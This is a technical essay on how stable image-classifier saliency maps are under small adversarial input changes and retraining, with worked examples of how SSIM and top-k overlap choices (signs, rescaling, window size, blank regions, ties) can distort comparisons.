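# Measuring how stable saliency maps are under adversarial attack and retraining

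## Saliency maps and the two ways they can change

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap next to the image, with the most important pixels brightest. Engineers use saliency maps to find out why a network mislabelled an image, and scientists use them to study what the images show. For example, *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) cites work that used them to find the regions of the retina related to anaemia, and other work that used them to help clinicians diagnose knee injuries from MRI scans.

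Both uses are complicated because the saliency map can change even when the predicted class stays the same. This can happen when someone alters the image too slightly for the eye to notice, or when someone retrains the same network from another random seed.

### Four kinds of map

An image classifier takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and computes a score $S_c(x)$, also called a logit, for each class $c$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

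The simple gradient is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) brought this map to deep networks, starting from a linear classifier. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass computes them all. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels. The result looks like a scatter of bright dots, denser on the object, with many stray dots in the background.

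A saliency map can be computed from the gradient of either the logit or the probability, and scores from the two conventions are not directly comparable. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, show that the derivatives of a probability shrink to zero as that probability approaches zero or one, so a very confident network has almost no gradient left to plot. They use logits for that reason. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, instead define the simple gradient on the output after the softmax.

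Even on logits, the simple gradient misses pixels whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although the input plainly moved the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

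$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives the input a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the pixel scores add up to the difference between the class score of the image and that of the baseline. The map looks crisper than the simple gradient, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the crispness may come from the photograph itself, since multiplying by pixel values copies its edges into the map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero.

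Smilkov and colleagues had a different complaint about gradients. They moved an image along a line so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel nevertheless swung sharply. SmoothGrad therefore averages the simple gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + z_j), \qquad z_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

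Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise. They found that setting $\sigma$ to 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. The map looks softer, with more of the object filled in and fewer stray dots.

Grad-CAM works near the other end of the network. A late convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, and add the grids up:

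$$L_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only the places that raise the score. For VGG, a widely used network at the time, the grid is 14 by 14 cells. Enlarging it to image size turns it into one or a few smooth blobs.

### Changing the image, changing the network

Woerl and colleagues write out everything a saliency map depends on. Training turns initial weights and a data set into final weights $\theta$, with some random choices along the way. The map is then a function $M(x; \theta)$ of the image $x$ and those weights. One can fix either the image or the weights and vary the other.

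Input stability is the similarity of $M(x; \theta)$ and $M(x + \delta; \theta)$, the maps of one network for an image and a slightly changed copy of it. Retraining stability is the similarity of $M(x; \theta_1)$ and $M(x; \theta_2)$, the maps of two separately trained networks for the same image. The usual measures of similarity are SSIM, which compares two maps window by window, and top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scored pixels that two maps have in common.

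For input stability one has to say how slight a change is slight. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call a map fragile if somebody can construct an image that looks the same and gets the same predicted class, yet has a substantially different map. They replace "looks the same" with a budget $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$. Two measures of size are common:

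$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An attack budget $\epsilon$ means very little without its norm and pixel scale. An L-infinity budget caps the change to each value, and Ghorbani and colleagues chose it for that tight control. An L2 budget caps the overall size of the change, which can be spread across the values in any way. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. An L2 budget of 255 can take one of them from darkest to brightest, or shift all of them by about two thirds of a level. A shift of 8 levels everywhere has an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of about 3,100.

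A measurement of retraining stability should specify what differed between the training runs. A random seed is the number that starts the training program's random number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the training images, and, in networks that use dropout, which units are switched off at each step. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these three factors in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks in which only one factor varied, plus a pool in which all three did, and compared the maps of two networks only where both predicted the same class. This restriction is sensible because maps for different predictions explain different things.

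Some experiments change the training data as well as the seed. Gong and colleagues swapped a tenth of the training data for test data, and Ye and Farnia trained two networks on separate sets of 500,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A low score in these experiments therefore partly reflects the change in data.

Good results on one kind of stability are no evidence of the other. Two toy classifiers with two pixels each make this plain.

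Suppose a linear classifier has score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the two pixels are equal in every training image. Plain gradient descent then changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them keeps the value set by the seed. If one seed starts the weights at $(1, -1)$, another starts them at $(-1, 1)$, and training adds 1 to each weight, the trained classifiers have weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. The two classifiers give the same score on any training image. The simple gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, so changing the image cannot change the map, and input stability is perfect. Retraining stability is as bad as it can be, because one classifier puts all the importance on the left pixel and the other puts it all on the right.

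Suppose instead that the score is the larger of the two pixels, and that the training data determine this function so well that every seed learns it. The saliency map is then perfectly stable under retraining. For an image with pixels $(0.50, 0.51)$, the simple gradient is $(0, 1)$. If each pixel changes by 0.01, to $(0.51, 0.50)$, the gradient becomes $(1, 0)$, while the score stays at 0.51. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also flips, from $(0, 0.51)$ to $(0.51, 0)$. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a similar effect in real networks, which are roughly linear in pieces with many transitions between the pieces, so a small change to an image near a transition can change the direction of its gradient.

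Ye and Farnia define stability in terms of the training data and the training run, and they state that it does not imply that a map withstands adversarial changes to the image. Gong and colleagues tested the two properties in separate experiments, using an L2-bounded attack on one network in the first and comparing two networks with different seeds in the second.

### When a map ought to change

It is tempting to treat every change in a map as an error of the method. For retraining this is often wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes: if two networks give equal outputs for all possible inputs, their maps are equal too, however different their weights. So when two seeds produce different gradient maps for one image, the networks really do compute different functions, even if they agree on every test image.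 The two linear classifiers above are a case in point. One of them ignores the right pixel and the other ignores the left, and each map is correct. (Grad-CAM carries no such guarantee, because its formula uses an internal layer.)

A map that did not respond to the network would be worse. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes a direct test that replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. Maps from the simple gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the backward pass, hardly changed, so their clean appearance depends little on what the network has learned. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports a weaker form of the problem. Maps from a completely randomised network were slightly better than noise at picking pixels whose deletion hurts the prediction, presumably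 because the architecture alone favours some parts of an image. The architecture can also make two maps similar.

How much a saliency map should change depends on what it is for. An engineer who is debugging wants to understand the particular network that made the mistake. If that network's seed led it to rely on the right-hand pixel, the map has to show that pixel, and a map that looked the same for every seed would hide the fault. Ye and Farnia therefore consider sensitivity to training useful for debugging.

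Someone who wants to learn about the data is in the opposite position. Woerl and colleagues describe a researcher who trains a classifier to predict a patient's outcome from tissue samples, then reads its maps to see which tissue features matter. The classifier is only a tool here. Its initial weights have nothing to do with the disease, so whatever they contribute to the map is noise. Woerl and colleagues conclude that maps that vary between seeds need not be wrong, but some of them must be incomplete.

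*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, contains an extreme case, with biological measurements in place of pixels. The measurements that gradient saliency selected under different seeds overlapped about as much as random picks would, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, where 0 is random selection and 1 is identical subsets. An ordinary t-test selected identical subsets each time because it doesn't use a seed. The seed can have a large effect when there are only thirteen samples, so a classifier with a million training images should be more stable than this. But a biologist who trained only one network would have had no warning that its list of "important" measurements depended on the seed.

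For this second kind of reader, the right answer in the linear example is that both pixels are equally informative, but neither network's map shows this. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about correlated features. If training can produce two equally good models, one relying more on feature A and the other on feature B, then a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them, so it cannot also be stable under retraining. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave A and B unranked, which their proposed method does by averaging over many models and reporting a tie. Their standard example is a credit model in which income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so the top factor in a rejected application can depend on the random seed. Most of their evidence comes from tabular data rather than images,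 but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly correlated.

Unlike retraining, an invisible change to the image leaves the network the same, so both kinds of reader would like the map to stay the same too. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy and gets a different location from a scan that looks identical. The change in the map may still be accurate. In the example with the larger of two pixels, the simple gradient is right about both images, because only the brighter pixel affects the score in each.

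Stability is therefore separate from fidelity and faithfulness. Fidelity is how close a modified map stays to the original map. Faithfulness is how well a map identifies the pixels that the network relies on. SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.15$ turns the maps $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ of that example into roughly $(0.48, 0.52)$ and $(0.52, 0.48)$, which greatly increases stability but greatly reduces fidelity. Whether it also reduces faithfulness depends on whether the map is meant to explain the network's behavior at the exact image or around it. A map that is the same for every image and every network is perfectly stable but uninformative, so faithfulness needs a separate test. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses images made of two blocks, one with a handwritten digit that determines the class and one with a plain square that carries no information about the class.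 The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial changes highlighted the digit and suppressed the square, while those of ordinary networks failed the test.

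## Comparing two maps with SSIM

Input stability and retraining stability both come down to comparing two arrays of pixel scores for the same picture. SSIM turns that comparison into one number. It is 1 for identical maps, usually near 0 for unrelated ones, and negative where one map tends to be bright and the other dark. The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep the sign of each score, or take its absolute value.
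2. Merge the three colour channels into one score per pixel.
3. Clip extreme scores.
4. Rescale both maps to a common range, such as 0 to 1.
5. Slide a small window over both maps and compute SSIM at each position.
6. Average the window scores.

Software libraries implement the last two steps. The researcher decides how to do the first four, and these decisions can move the result from one end of the scale to the other.

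### From photographs to saliency maps

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to predict how good a compressed or damaged photograph looks to people, which the usual measure, mean squared error, did badly. They damaged a photograph of a boat in five ways that gave nearly the same mean squared error. SSIM was 0.99 when they added a constant to every pixel, 0.71 when they blurred the photograph and 0.69 when they compressed it heavily, which agrees much better with how the pictures look. SSIM also predicted viewers' ratings of 344 compressed photographs better than the other measures they tried.

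Researchers seem to have first used SSIM to compare saliency maps in 2018, in experiments that replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an early version of that work, used only Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. Its successor, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added SSIM, but only for ImageNet, on the grounds that the measure suits natural images better than small pictures of digits and clothes.

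In those experiments, a high SSIM counted against a method because its maps should have changed, but in stability studies it counts in the method's favor. Ye and Farnia use SSIM to compare maps from separately trained networks. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use it to measure input stability. They add Gaussian noise to an image, require that the prediction stay the same, and compare the maps for the original and noisy images.

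### The formula

Let $a$ and $b$ be the same window cut out of two maps. Write $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ for their means, $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for their variances, and $\sigma_{ab}$ for their covariance. Wang and colleagues multiply three comparisons, of brightness, contrast and structure:

$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b}{C_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2}, \qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_a\sigma_b}{C_2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}, \qquad s = \frac{C_3 + \sigma_{ab}}{C_3 + \sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

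They set $C_3 = C_2/2$. The numerator of $c$ is then exactly twice the denominator of $s$, the two cancel, and the product becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(C_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b)(C_2 + 2\sigma_{ab})}{(C_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2)(C_2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2)}$$

The mean term, $l$, is 1 when both windows are equally bright. It depends more on the ratio of the means than on their difference, so it is very sensitive to small differences near black. Means of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.98, while means of 0 and 0.1 give 0.01. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) demonstrate this with plain grey pictures in *Understanding SSIM*. A black picture and one at grey level 2 out of 255 are hard to tell apart but score only 0.62. Most of a typical saliency map is dark, so a slight difference in background level can lower the score a lot.

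The variance and covariance term is high when pixel values in the two windows rise and fall together by similar amounts, and negative when one window is bright where the other is dark. Without the constant, $s$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found no scientific support for the idea that this coefficient matches what people perceive as structure, so even for photographs it is safer to treat SSIM as a statistic than as a model of human vision.

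The constants prevent division by zero. An earlier version of the index had none, and it gave unstable results wherever an image was nearly flat. Wang and colleagues set

$$C_1 = (0.01\,L)^2, \qquad C_2 = (0.03\,L)^2$$

where $L$ is the data range, the distance between the lowest and highest possible value. For maps between 0 and 1 this gives $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. They called the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and found that it made little difference in their experiments. That reassurance came from photographs, and it doesn't carry over to saliency maps. $C_2$ equals the variance of a window whose standard deviation is 3 percent of the range. When the variation in both windows is well below that, the formula treats them almost as if they were blank, and many windows of a saliency map are that faint.

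### One window by hand

Take a window of four pixels, with scores $(1,0,0,0)$ in one map and $(0,1,0,0)$ in the other. Both means are 0.25, so the mean term is 1. Both variances are $0.25 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$. The two bright pixels never coincide, so the average product of the scores is zero and the covariance is $0 - 0.25^2 = -0.0625$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = 1 \times \frac{2(-0.0625) + 0.0009}{0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0.0009} = \frac{-0.1241}{0.3759} \approx -0.33$$

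The bright pixel has moved by one place, and a person would call the two heatmaps nearly the same, but their SSIM score is lower than that of two unrelated maps.

Moving the pixel further away raises the score. If it leaves the window, the comparison is between $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,0)$, and SSIM is 0.000008, practically zero. SSIM does not reflect distances larger than the window. A low score on a map of scattered dots, such as a simple gradient, may therefore mean that the dots have shifted slightly or that they have moved somewhere else entirely.

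### Preparing the maps

SSIM can depend heavily on whether the maps keep their signs. Two windows with scores $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,-1,1)$ have an SSIM close to $-1$, but taking absolute values makes them identical and raises it to 1. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), an early reply to the weight-randomisation experiments, reports the same effect with rank correlation. The correlation between Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits from a trained and a randomised network was nearly 1 with absolute values and 0 with signed values.

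Absolute values work for locating important pixels, but signs are needed if it matters whether a pixel counts for or against the class. Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for nonnegative values, and signed maps can produce misleading scores. For example, with a data range of 2, comparing $(1,0,0,0)$ with its negative, $(-1,0,0,0)$, gives a mean term of about $-0.99$ and a variance and covariance term of about $-0.98$. Their product is $+0.97$, which wrongly indicates that the two opposite maps are almost identical. Moving both maps from the range $[-1,1]$ to $[0,1]$, with zero at 0.5, changes the score to $-0.87$. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used signed maps scaled to $[-1,1]$. The problem should be small for simple gradients, because positive and negative scores mix within a window and keep the means near zero. It is more serious for maps with large areas of one sign.

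**Colour channels.** If a pixel has channel scores of 0.5, $-0.5$ and 0, their sum is 0, their largest absolute value (which Simonyan and colleagues use) is 0.5, and the sum of their absolute values is 1. Any of the three is defensible, but a signed sum erases pixels whose channel scores cancel out.

SSIM should also be computed on the array of scores, not on a coloured picture of it. The usual conversion to grey maps many colours to the same level, and Nilsson and Akenine-Möller show pairs of visibly different colours that have an SSIM of about 0.99 as a result.

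**Clipping.** Gradient maps often contain a few pixels with scores far above the rest. Smilkov and colleagues capped their maps at the 99th percentile before plotting them for this reason. The cap matters just as much for SSIM, as a formula from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, helps to show. For two unrelated windows with equal means, the covariance is zero and SSIM reduces to

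$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

If the scores in both windows have a standard deviation of 0.2, SSIM is 0.01, as it should be for unrelated maps. If each map then gains one pixel, outside the window, that is ten times as bright as the previous maximum, rescaling to the range 0 to 1 divides every other score by ten. The standard deviation in both windows falls to 0.02 and SSIM rises to 0.53, although the windows agree no more than before. Clipping therefore has to come before rescaling, because otherwise the outlier sets the scale.

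Before computing SSIM, one can rescale each map by its own minimum and maximum, or rescale both maps by the same factor. The two methods give very different results when one map is a faint copy of the other. For $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0.1,0,0,0)$, separate rescaling gives an SSIM of 1 and a common factor gives 0.04. Sundararajan and Taly object that separate rescaling destroys information. The scores of Integrated Gradients add up to a meaningful total, and in their experiment that total approached zero as they randomised the network, but the rescaled pictures could not show this change. For retraining stability, separate rescaling is usually the better choice, since two networks can rank the pixels identically while their class scores differ in overall size.

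Rescaling signed maps to the range 0 to 1 can move zero to a different value in each map. If one map runs from $-0.2$ to 1 and another from $-1$ to 1, a score of zero becomes 0.17 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value instead keeps zero at 0 in both.

Binder and colleagues divided by the second moment, which depends on all the squared scores. This reduces the influence of a single extreme pixel, but the map no longer has a fixed maximum, so the researcher must choose $L$ another way.

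A wrong $L$ distorts the score more than any of these choices. Software for 8-bit pictures uses $L = 255$. With that setting and maps between 0 and 1, $C_2$ is 58.5, far larger than any variance in the map. The score in the hand-worked example rises from $-0.33$ to 0.99.

### Blank regions raise the score

In two windows that are zero everywhere, all the means, variances and covariances vanish and only the constants remain:

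$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 \, C_2}{C_1 \, C_2} = 1$$

Two blank windows have an SSIM of exactly 1, the same as two windows that share a detailed pattern. Suppose the saliency maps of two networks each consist of 100 windows. One map has bright pixels in five windows, the other has them in five different windows, and the remaining 90 are blank in both. Each of the ten windows with bright pixels is compared with a blank one and scores practically 0. Mean SSIM is $(90 \times 1 + 10 \times 0)/100 = 0.90$, although the two maps have no salient pixel in common.

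Real windows overlap because they move one pixel at a time, but the arithmetic is similar. With a uniform window of 7 by 7 pixels, a single bright pixel affects 49 window positions. If two maps of 224 by 224 pixels each contain one bright pixel, and those pixels are far apart, the maps differ in 98 of about 50,000 window positions and their SSIM is 0.998.

Several kinds of map have large blank areas for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients leaves black pixels blank, and these make up nearly 80 percent of the pixels in the handwritten digit images that Sundararajan and Taly examined. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Thresholding a map also creates blank areas, which is a reason to be careful with the high SSIM of Sparsified SmoothGrad, a variant that sets low scores to zero.

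A simple correction is to average only over windows in which at least one of the maps is not blank. In the example with 100 windows, this lowers the score from 0.90 to 0. Wang and colleagues allowed for averages that give some regions more weight than others. Even the ordinary mean can give less weight to pixels near the edges. *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on SSIM for floating-point data, points out that the original program and the version in scikit-image, a popular Python library, both leave windows at the border out of the average.

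### Window size and enlarged maps

The original SSIM window is 11 by 11 pixels, with Gaussian weights that have a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The default in scikit-image is 7 by 7, according to *Image Thresholding* (2026). *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used scikit-image with a 5 by 5 window, and Ye and Farnia changed the library's settings to match the original. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) tests several common SSIM programs because their design choices differ.

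The window size changes how much a small shift lowers SSIM. In the hand-worked example, moving one bright pixel by one place inside a window of four gave a score of $-0.33$. With the same two pixels in an otherwise blank uniform window of 7 by 7, the score is 0.002, and with 11 by 11 it is 0.04. Picture size matters too. Bhusal and colleagues compare maps for clothing pictures of 28 by 28 pixels and for photographs that they trained on at 224 by 224. An 11 by 11 window would cover 15 percent of a clothing picture but 0.2 percent of a photograph, so SSIM values from the two data sets would not be comparable.

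Enlarging a coarse map raises its score. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller compared a picture that brightens steadily from left to right with its mirror image. The structure term was $-0.90$ at 16 by 16 pixels, as expected for opposite gradients, but 0.86 at 256 by 256 pixels. The larger picture spreads the same change in brightness over more pixels, so each window contains very little variation and the constants in the SSIM formula dominate the term.

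Grad-CAM maps always go through this kind of enlargement. For example, if neighbouring cells in a 14 by 14 grid differ by 0.1 and a second grid has the slope reversed, SSIM with the original window is $-0.96$ where the means are equal. Enlarging both grids smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels raises it to 0.67, although the enlargement adds no information.

This helps to explain the gap in Ye and Farnia's results. For two networks trained on separate halves of their data, mean SSIM was 0.163 for the simple gradient and 0.872 for Grad-CAM. They attribute the high value to Grad-CAM's concentrated, block-like patterns, and note that top-k overlap remained modest. They may also have computed SSIM on images that included the original photograph, since they drew their Grad-CAM maps as coloured heatmaps on top of it and set the data range to 255 for colour images. Both images in each comparison would then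 contain the same photograph, which would raise the score regardless of what the networks had learned.

Noise has the opposite effect and pulls SSIM towards zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among windows with given means and no negative covariance, the expected magnitude of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for random noise. They conclude that SSIM cannot separate the effect of changing the network from the amount of noise in the maps, and warn against using it to rank methods in the randomisation test. The warning applies equally to stability, because when a smooth method gets a higher SSIM than a grainy one, part of the difference comes from the texture of the maps. Comparing the same method before and after a change in training is safer, provided that the change doesn't also make the maps smoother or emptier.

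### What to report

Published studies vary a great deal in how much they disclose. Ye and Farnia list the weighting, its standard deviation, the type of covariance and the data range. Bhusal and colleagues define their measure by reference to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and give no window, data range, treatment of signs or treatment of colour channels, so nobody could reproduce their SSIM values from the description alone. A reader needs to know:

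- whether the maps are signed or absolute, and how signed maps were shifted;
- how the colour channels were merged;
- the percentile at which scores were clipped, if any;
- how the maps were rescaled, and whether separately or by a common factor;
- the data range $L$, and the constants if they differ from the usual ones;
- the size of the window, its weights, and whether the variances are population or sample variances;
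- the original size of a coarse map and the method of enlargement;
- which windows the average leaves out, and what share of the rest is blank in both maps.

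## Comparing two maps by their top-k pixels

An SSIM value depends on how the researcher rescales the two maps. Top-k overlap doesn't, because it uses the scores only to rank the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues adopted it because readers of a map often care only about the most important pixels. The procedure is short:

1. Merge the colour channels into one score per pixel, as for SSIM.
2. Rank the pixels in each map, by signed score or by absolute score.
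3. Keep the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in each map.
4. Count the pixels that appear in both sets and divide by $k$.

The choice between signed and absolute scores also affects the overlap. Take the maps $(0.9, -0.8, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.7, -0.6, 0.1, 0.4)$ with $k = 2$. By absolute score, both sets contain the first two pixels, so the overlap is 1. By signed score, the top pixels are 1 and 3 in the first map and 1 and 4 in the second, so the overlap is 0.5. Ghorbani and colleagues rank absolute scores. Apicella and colleagues define the set by the highest scores, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks last unless one takes absolute values first.

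### Three scores with similar names

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two sets of top pixels. Papers report their similarity in three ways:

$$r = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The top-k overlap used so far is the shared fraction $r$. When both sets contain $k$ pixels, the denominator of the Dice score is $2k$ and the score equals $r$. The two measures can differ when a threshold selects the pixels, because the sets can then have different sizes. If one map has 100 pixels above the threshold, the other has 300, and they share 100, the Dice score is 0.5, while the shared fraction is 1 or 0.33 depending on whether we divide by 100 or 300.

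IoU is lower than $r$ except at 0 and 1. The two sets share $rk$ pixels, so their union contains $k + k - rk = (2 - r)k$ pixels, and therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{rk}{(2-r)k} = \frac{r}{2-r}, \qquad r = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

A shared fraction of 0.30 is an IoU of $0.30/1.70 = 0.18$. Ye and Farnia report a mean IoU of 0.061 between the top 500 pixels of simple gradients from two networks trained on separate data, which is a shared fraction of $0.122/1.061 = 0.115$, or about 57 of the 500 pixels. When overlap is low, IoU is roughly half the shared fraction, so a reader who compares an IoU from one paper with a shared fraction from another could see a twofold difference in stability that does not exist.

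The conversion from IoU to shared fraction is exact for one image but approximate for an average over images. If two maps share all their top-k pixels on one image and none on another, the mean IoU and the mean shared fraction are both 0.5, but converting the mean IoU gives 0.67. Converting a mean IoU can overestimate the mean shared fraction but never underestimate it, so 0.115 is an upper limit on the mean shared fraction in Ye and Farnia's experiment.

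### Choosing k

Ye and Farnia used $k = 500$, which is 1 percent of a map of 224 by 224 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 for ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. Apicella and colleagues used 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent.

A small $k$ shows only whether two maps agree on their peaks, so it misses other differences, such as a second object that only one map highlights. It is also a strict test for coarse maps. Ye and Farnia's Grad-CAM comparison used ResNet50, whose last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid for a 224 by 224 image. Each cell covers 1,024 pixels of the enlarged map, so the top 500 pixels fill less than half the area of one cell. Two maps can highlight the same broad region but share few of these pixels because their peaks are too far apart. This is probably one reason why Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.110 despite its mean SSIM of 0.872.

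A large $k$ includes pixels that hardly matter to either network. It also raises the overlap that unrelated maps would have by chance. When $k$ covers the whole image, the overlap is always 1.

Which of two methods scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose one method gives two maps that agree on their top 100 pixels and on nothing after that, while another gives maps that share half their pixels at every $k$. The first method scores higher at $k = 100$ (1 against 0.5) and lower at $k = 1000$ (0.1 against 0.5). A plot of overlap against $k$ would show this reversal, but the overlap at a single $k$ would not. Apicella and colleagues compared several values of $k$ and found that the overlap changed, but the order of their training conditions mostly stayed the same, with a few exchanges between conditions whose scores were close. *Where electrons conduct and where to change it* (2026), a physics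 paper that compares importance maps over atoms, reports overlap at 1 and 5 percent.

One also has to specify whether $k$ counts pixels or individual colour-channel values. Apicella and colleagues treat each channel value as a separate feature, so 10 percent of a CIFAR-10 image is about 307 features, whereas 10 percent of its pixels is about 102. If one map selects a pixel's red value and the other selects its green value, they select the same pixel but different features.

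**Ties.** When two maps contain many zeros, the way the sorting program breaks ties can produce a high overlap. For example, two 28 by 28 pixel maps might each have 100 nonzero scores, all in different places, and blank top rows. At $k = 200$, each set needs another 100 pixels with a score of zero. A program that breaks ties by position picks the same 100 pixels from the top rows of both maps, so the overlap is 0.5 even though the maps share no salient pixels. To avoid this, one can keep $k$ below the number of nonzero pixels in either map, or break ties at random, separately for each map.

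### Tolerating small shifts

The one-pixel shift that gave an SSIM of $-0.33$ in the hand-worked example also reduces top-k overlap to 0 at $k = 1$. If a map is a thin bright line along the side of a building, moving the line sideways by one pixel reduces the overlap from 1 to 0, although a person would read both maps the same way.

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024), argue that this makes maps look more fragile than they are, and makes random noise look like a strong attack. Earlier experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues support this argument. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels, less than 30 percent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, but the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. Of the three measures they used, how far a map's centre of mass moved agreed best with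 how different the maps looked to people.

Kamath and colleagues' remedy is to count a pixel as shared if the other map has a top pixel close to it. One chooses a tolerance $w$ and expands a set $A$ to $N_w(A)$, which contains every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a member of $A$. Each top pixel thus becomes a square with sides of $2w + 1$ pixels. With $A$ from the original image and $B$ from the changed one, there are two scores:

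$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap N_w(B)|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_w(A) \cap B|}{k}$$

Precision is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel nearby, and recall is the share of the new top pixels that have an original one nearby. Both equal ordinary top-k overlap when $w = 0$.

For one photograph of a flower, an attack that directly targeted top-k overlap reduced it to 0.14 at $k = 1000$. Precision was 0.37 and recall 0.25 with $w = 1$, and they were 0.62 and 0.40 with $w = 2$. On two sets of small pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, the average overlap after the attack was near 0.4, but precision with $w = 1$ was above 0.9. So on the small pictures, the attack mostly moved top pixels to neighbouring positions.

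Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the top pixels often crowd into one small area even when several parts of the image are important. Their second proposal spreads them out before the comparison:

1. Select the pixel with the highest score.
2. Rule out all pixels within $w$ rows and columns of it.
3. Select the highest-scored pixel that remains, and repeat until there are $k$ pixels.

They state that this selection has the highest total score of any set with the required spacing, but that is not always true. With scores of 5, 6, 5 and 0 in a row, $w = 1$ and $k = 2$, the procedure selects the 6 and then the 0, for a total of 6. The two 5s also satisfy the spacing rule and add up to 10. Despite this error, the procedure still works for spreading out the pixels.

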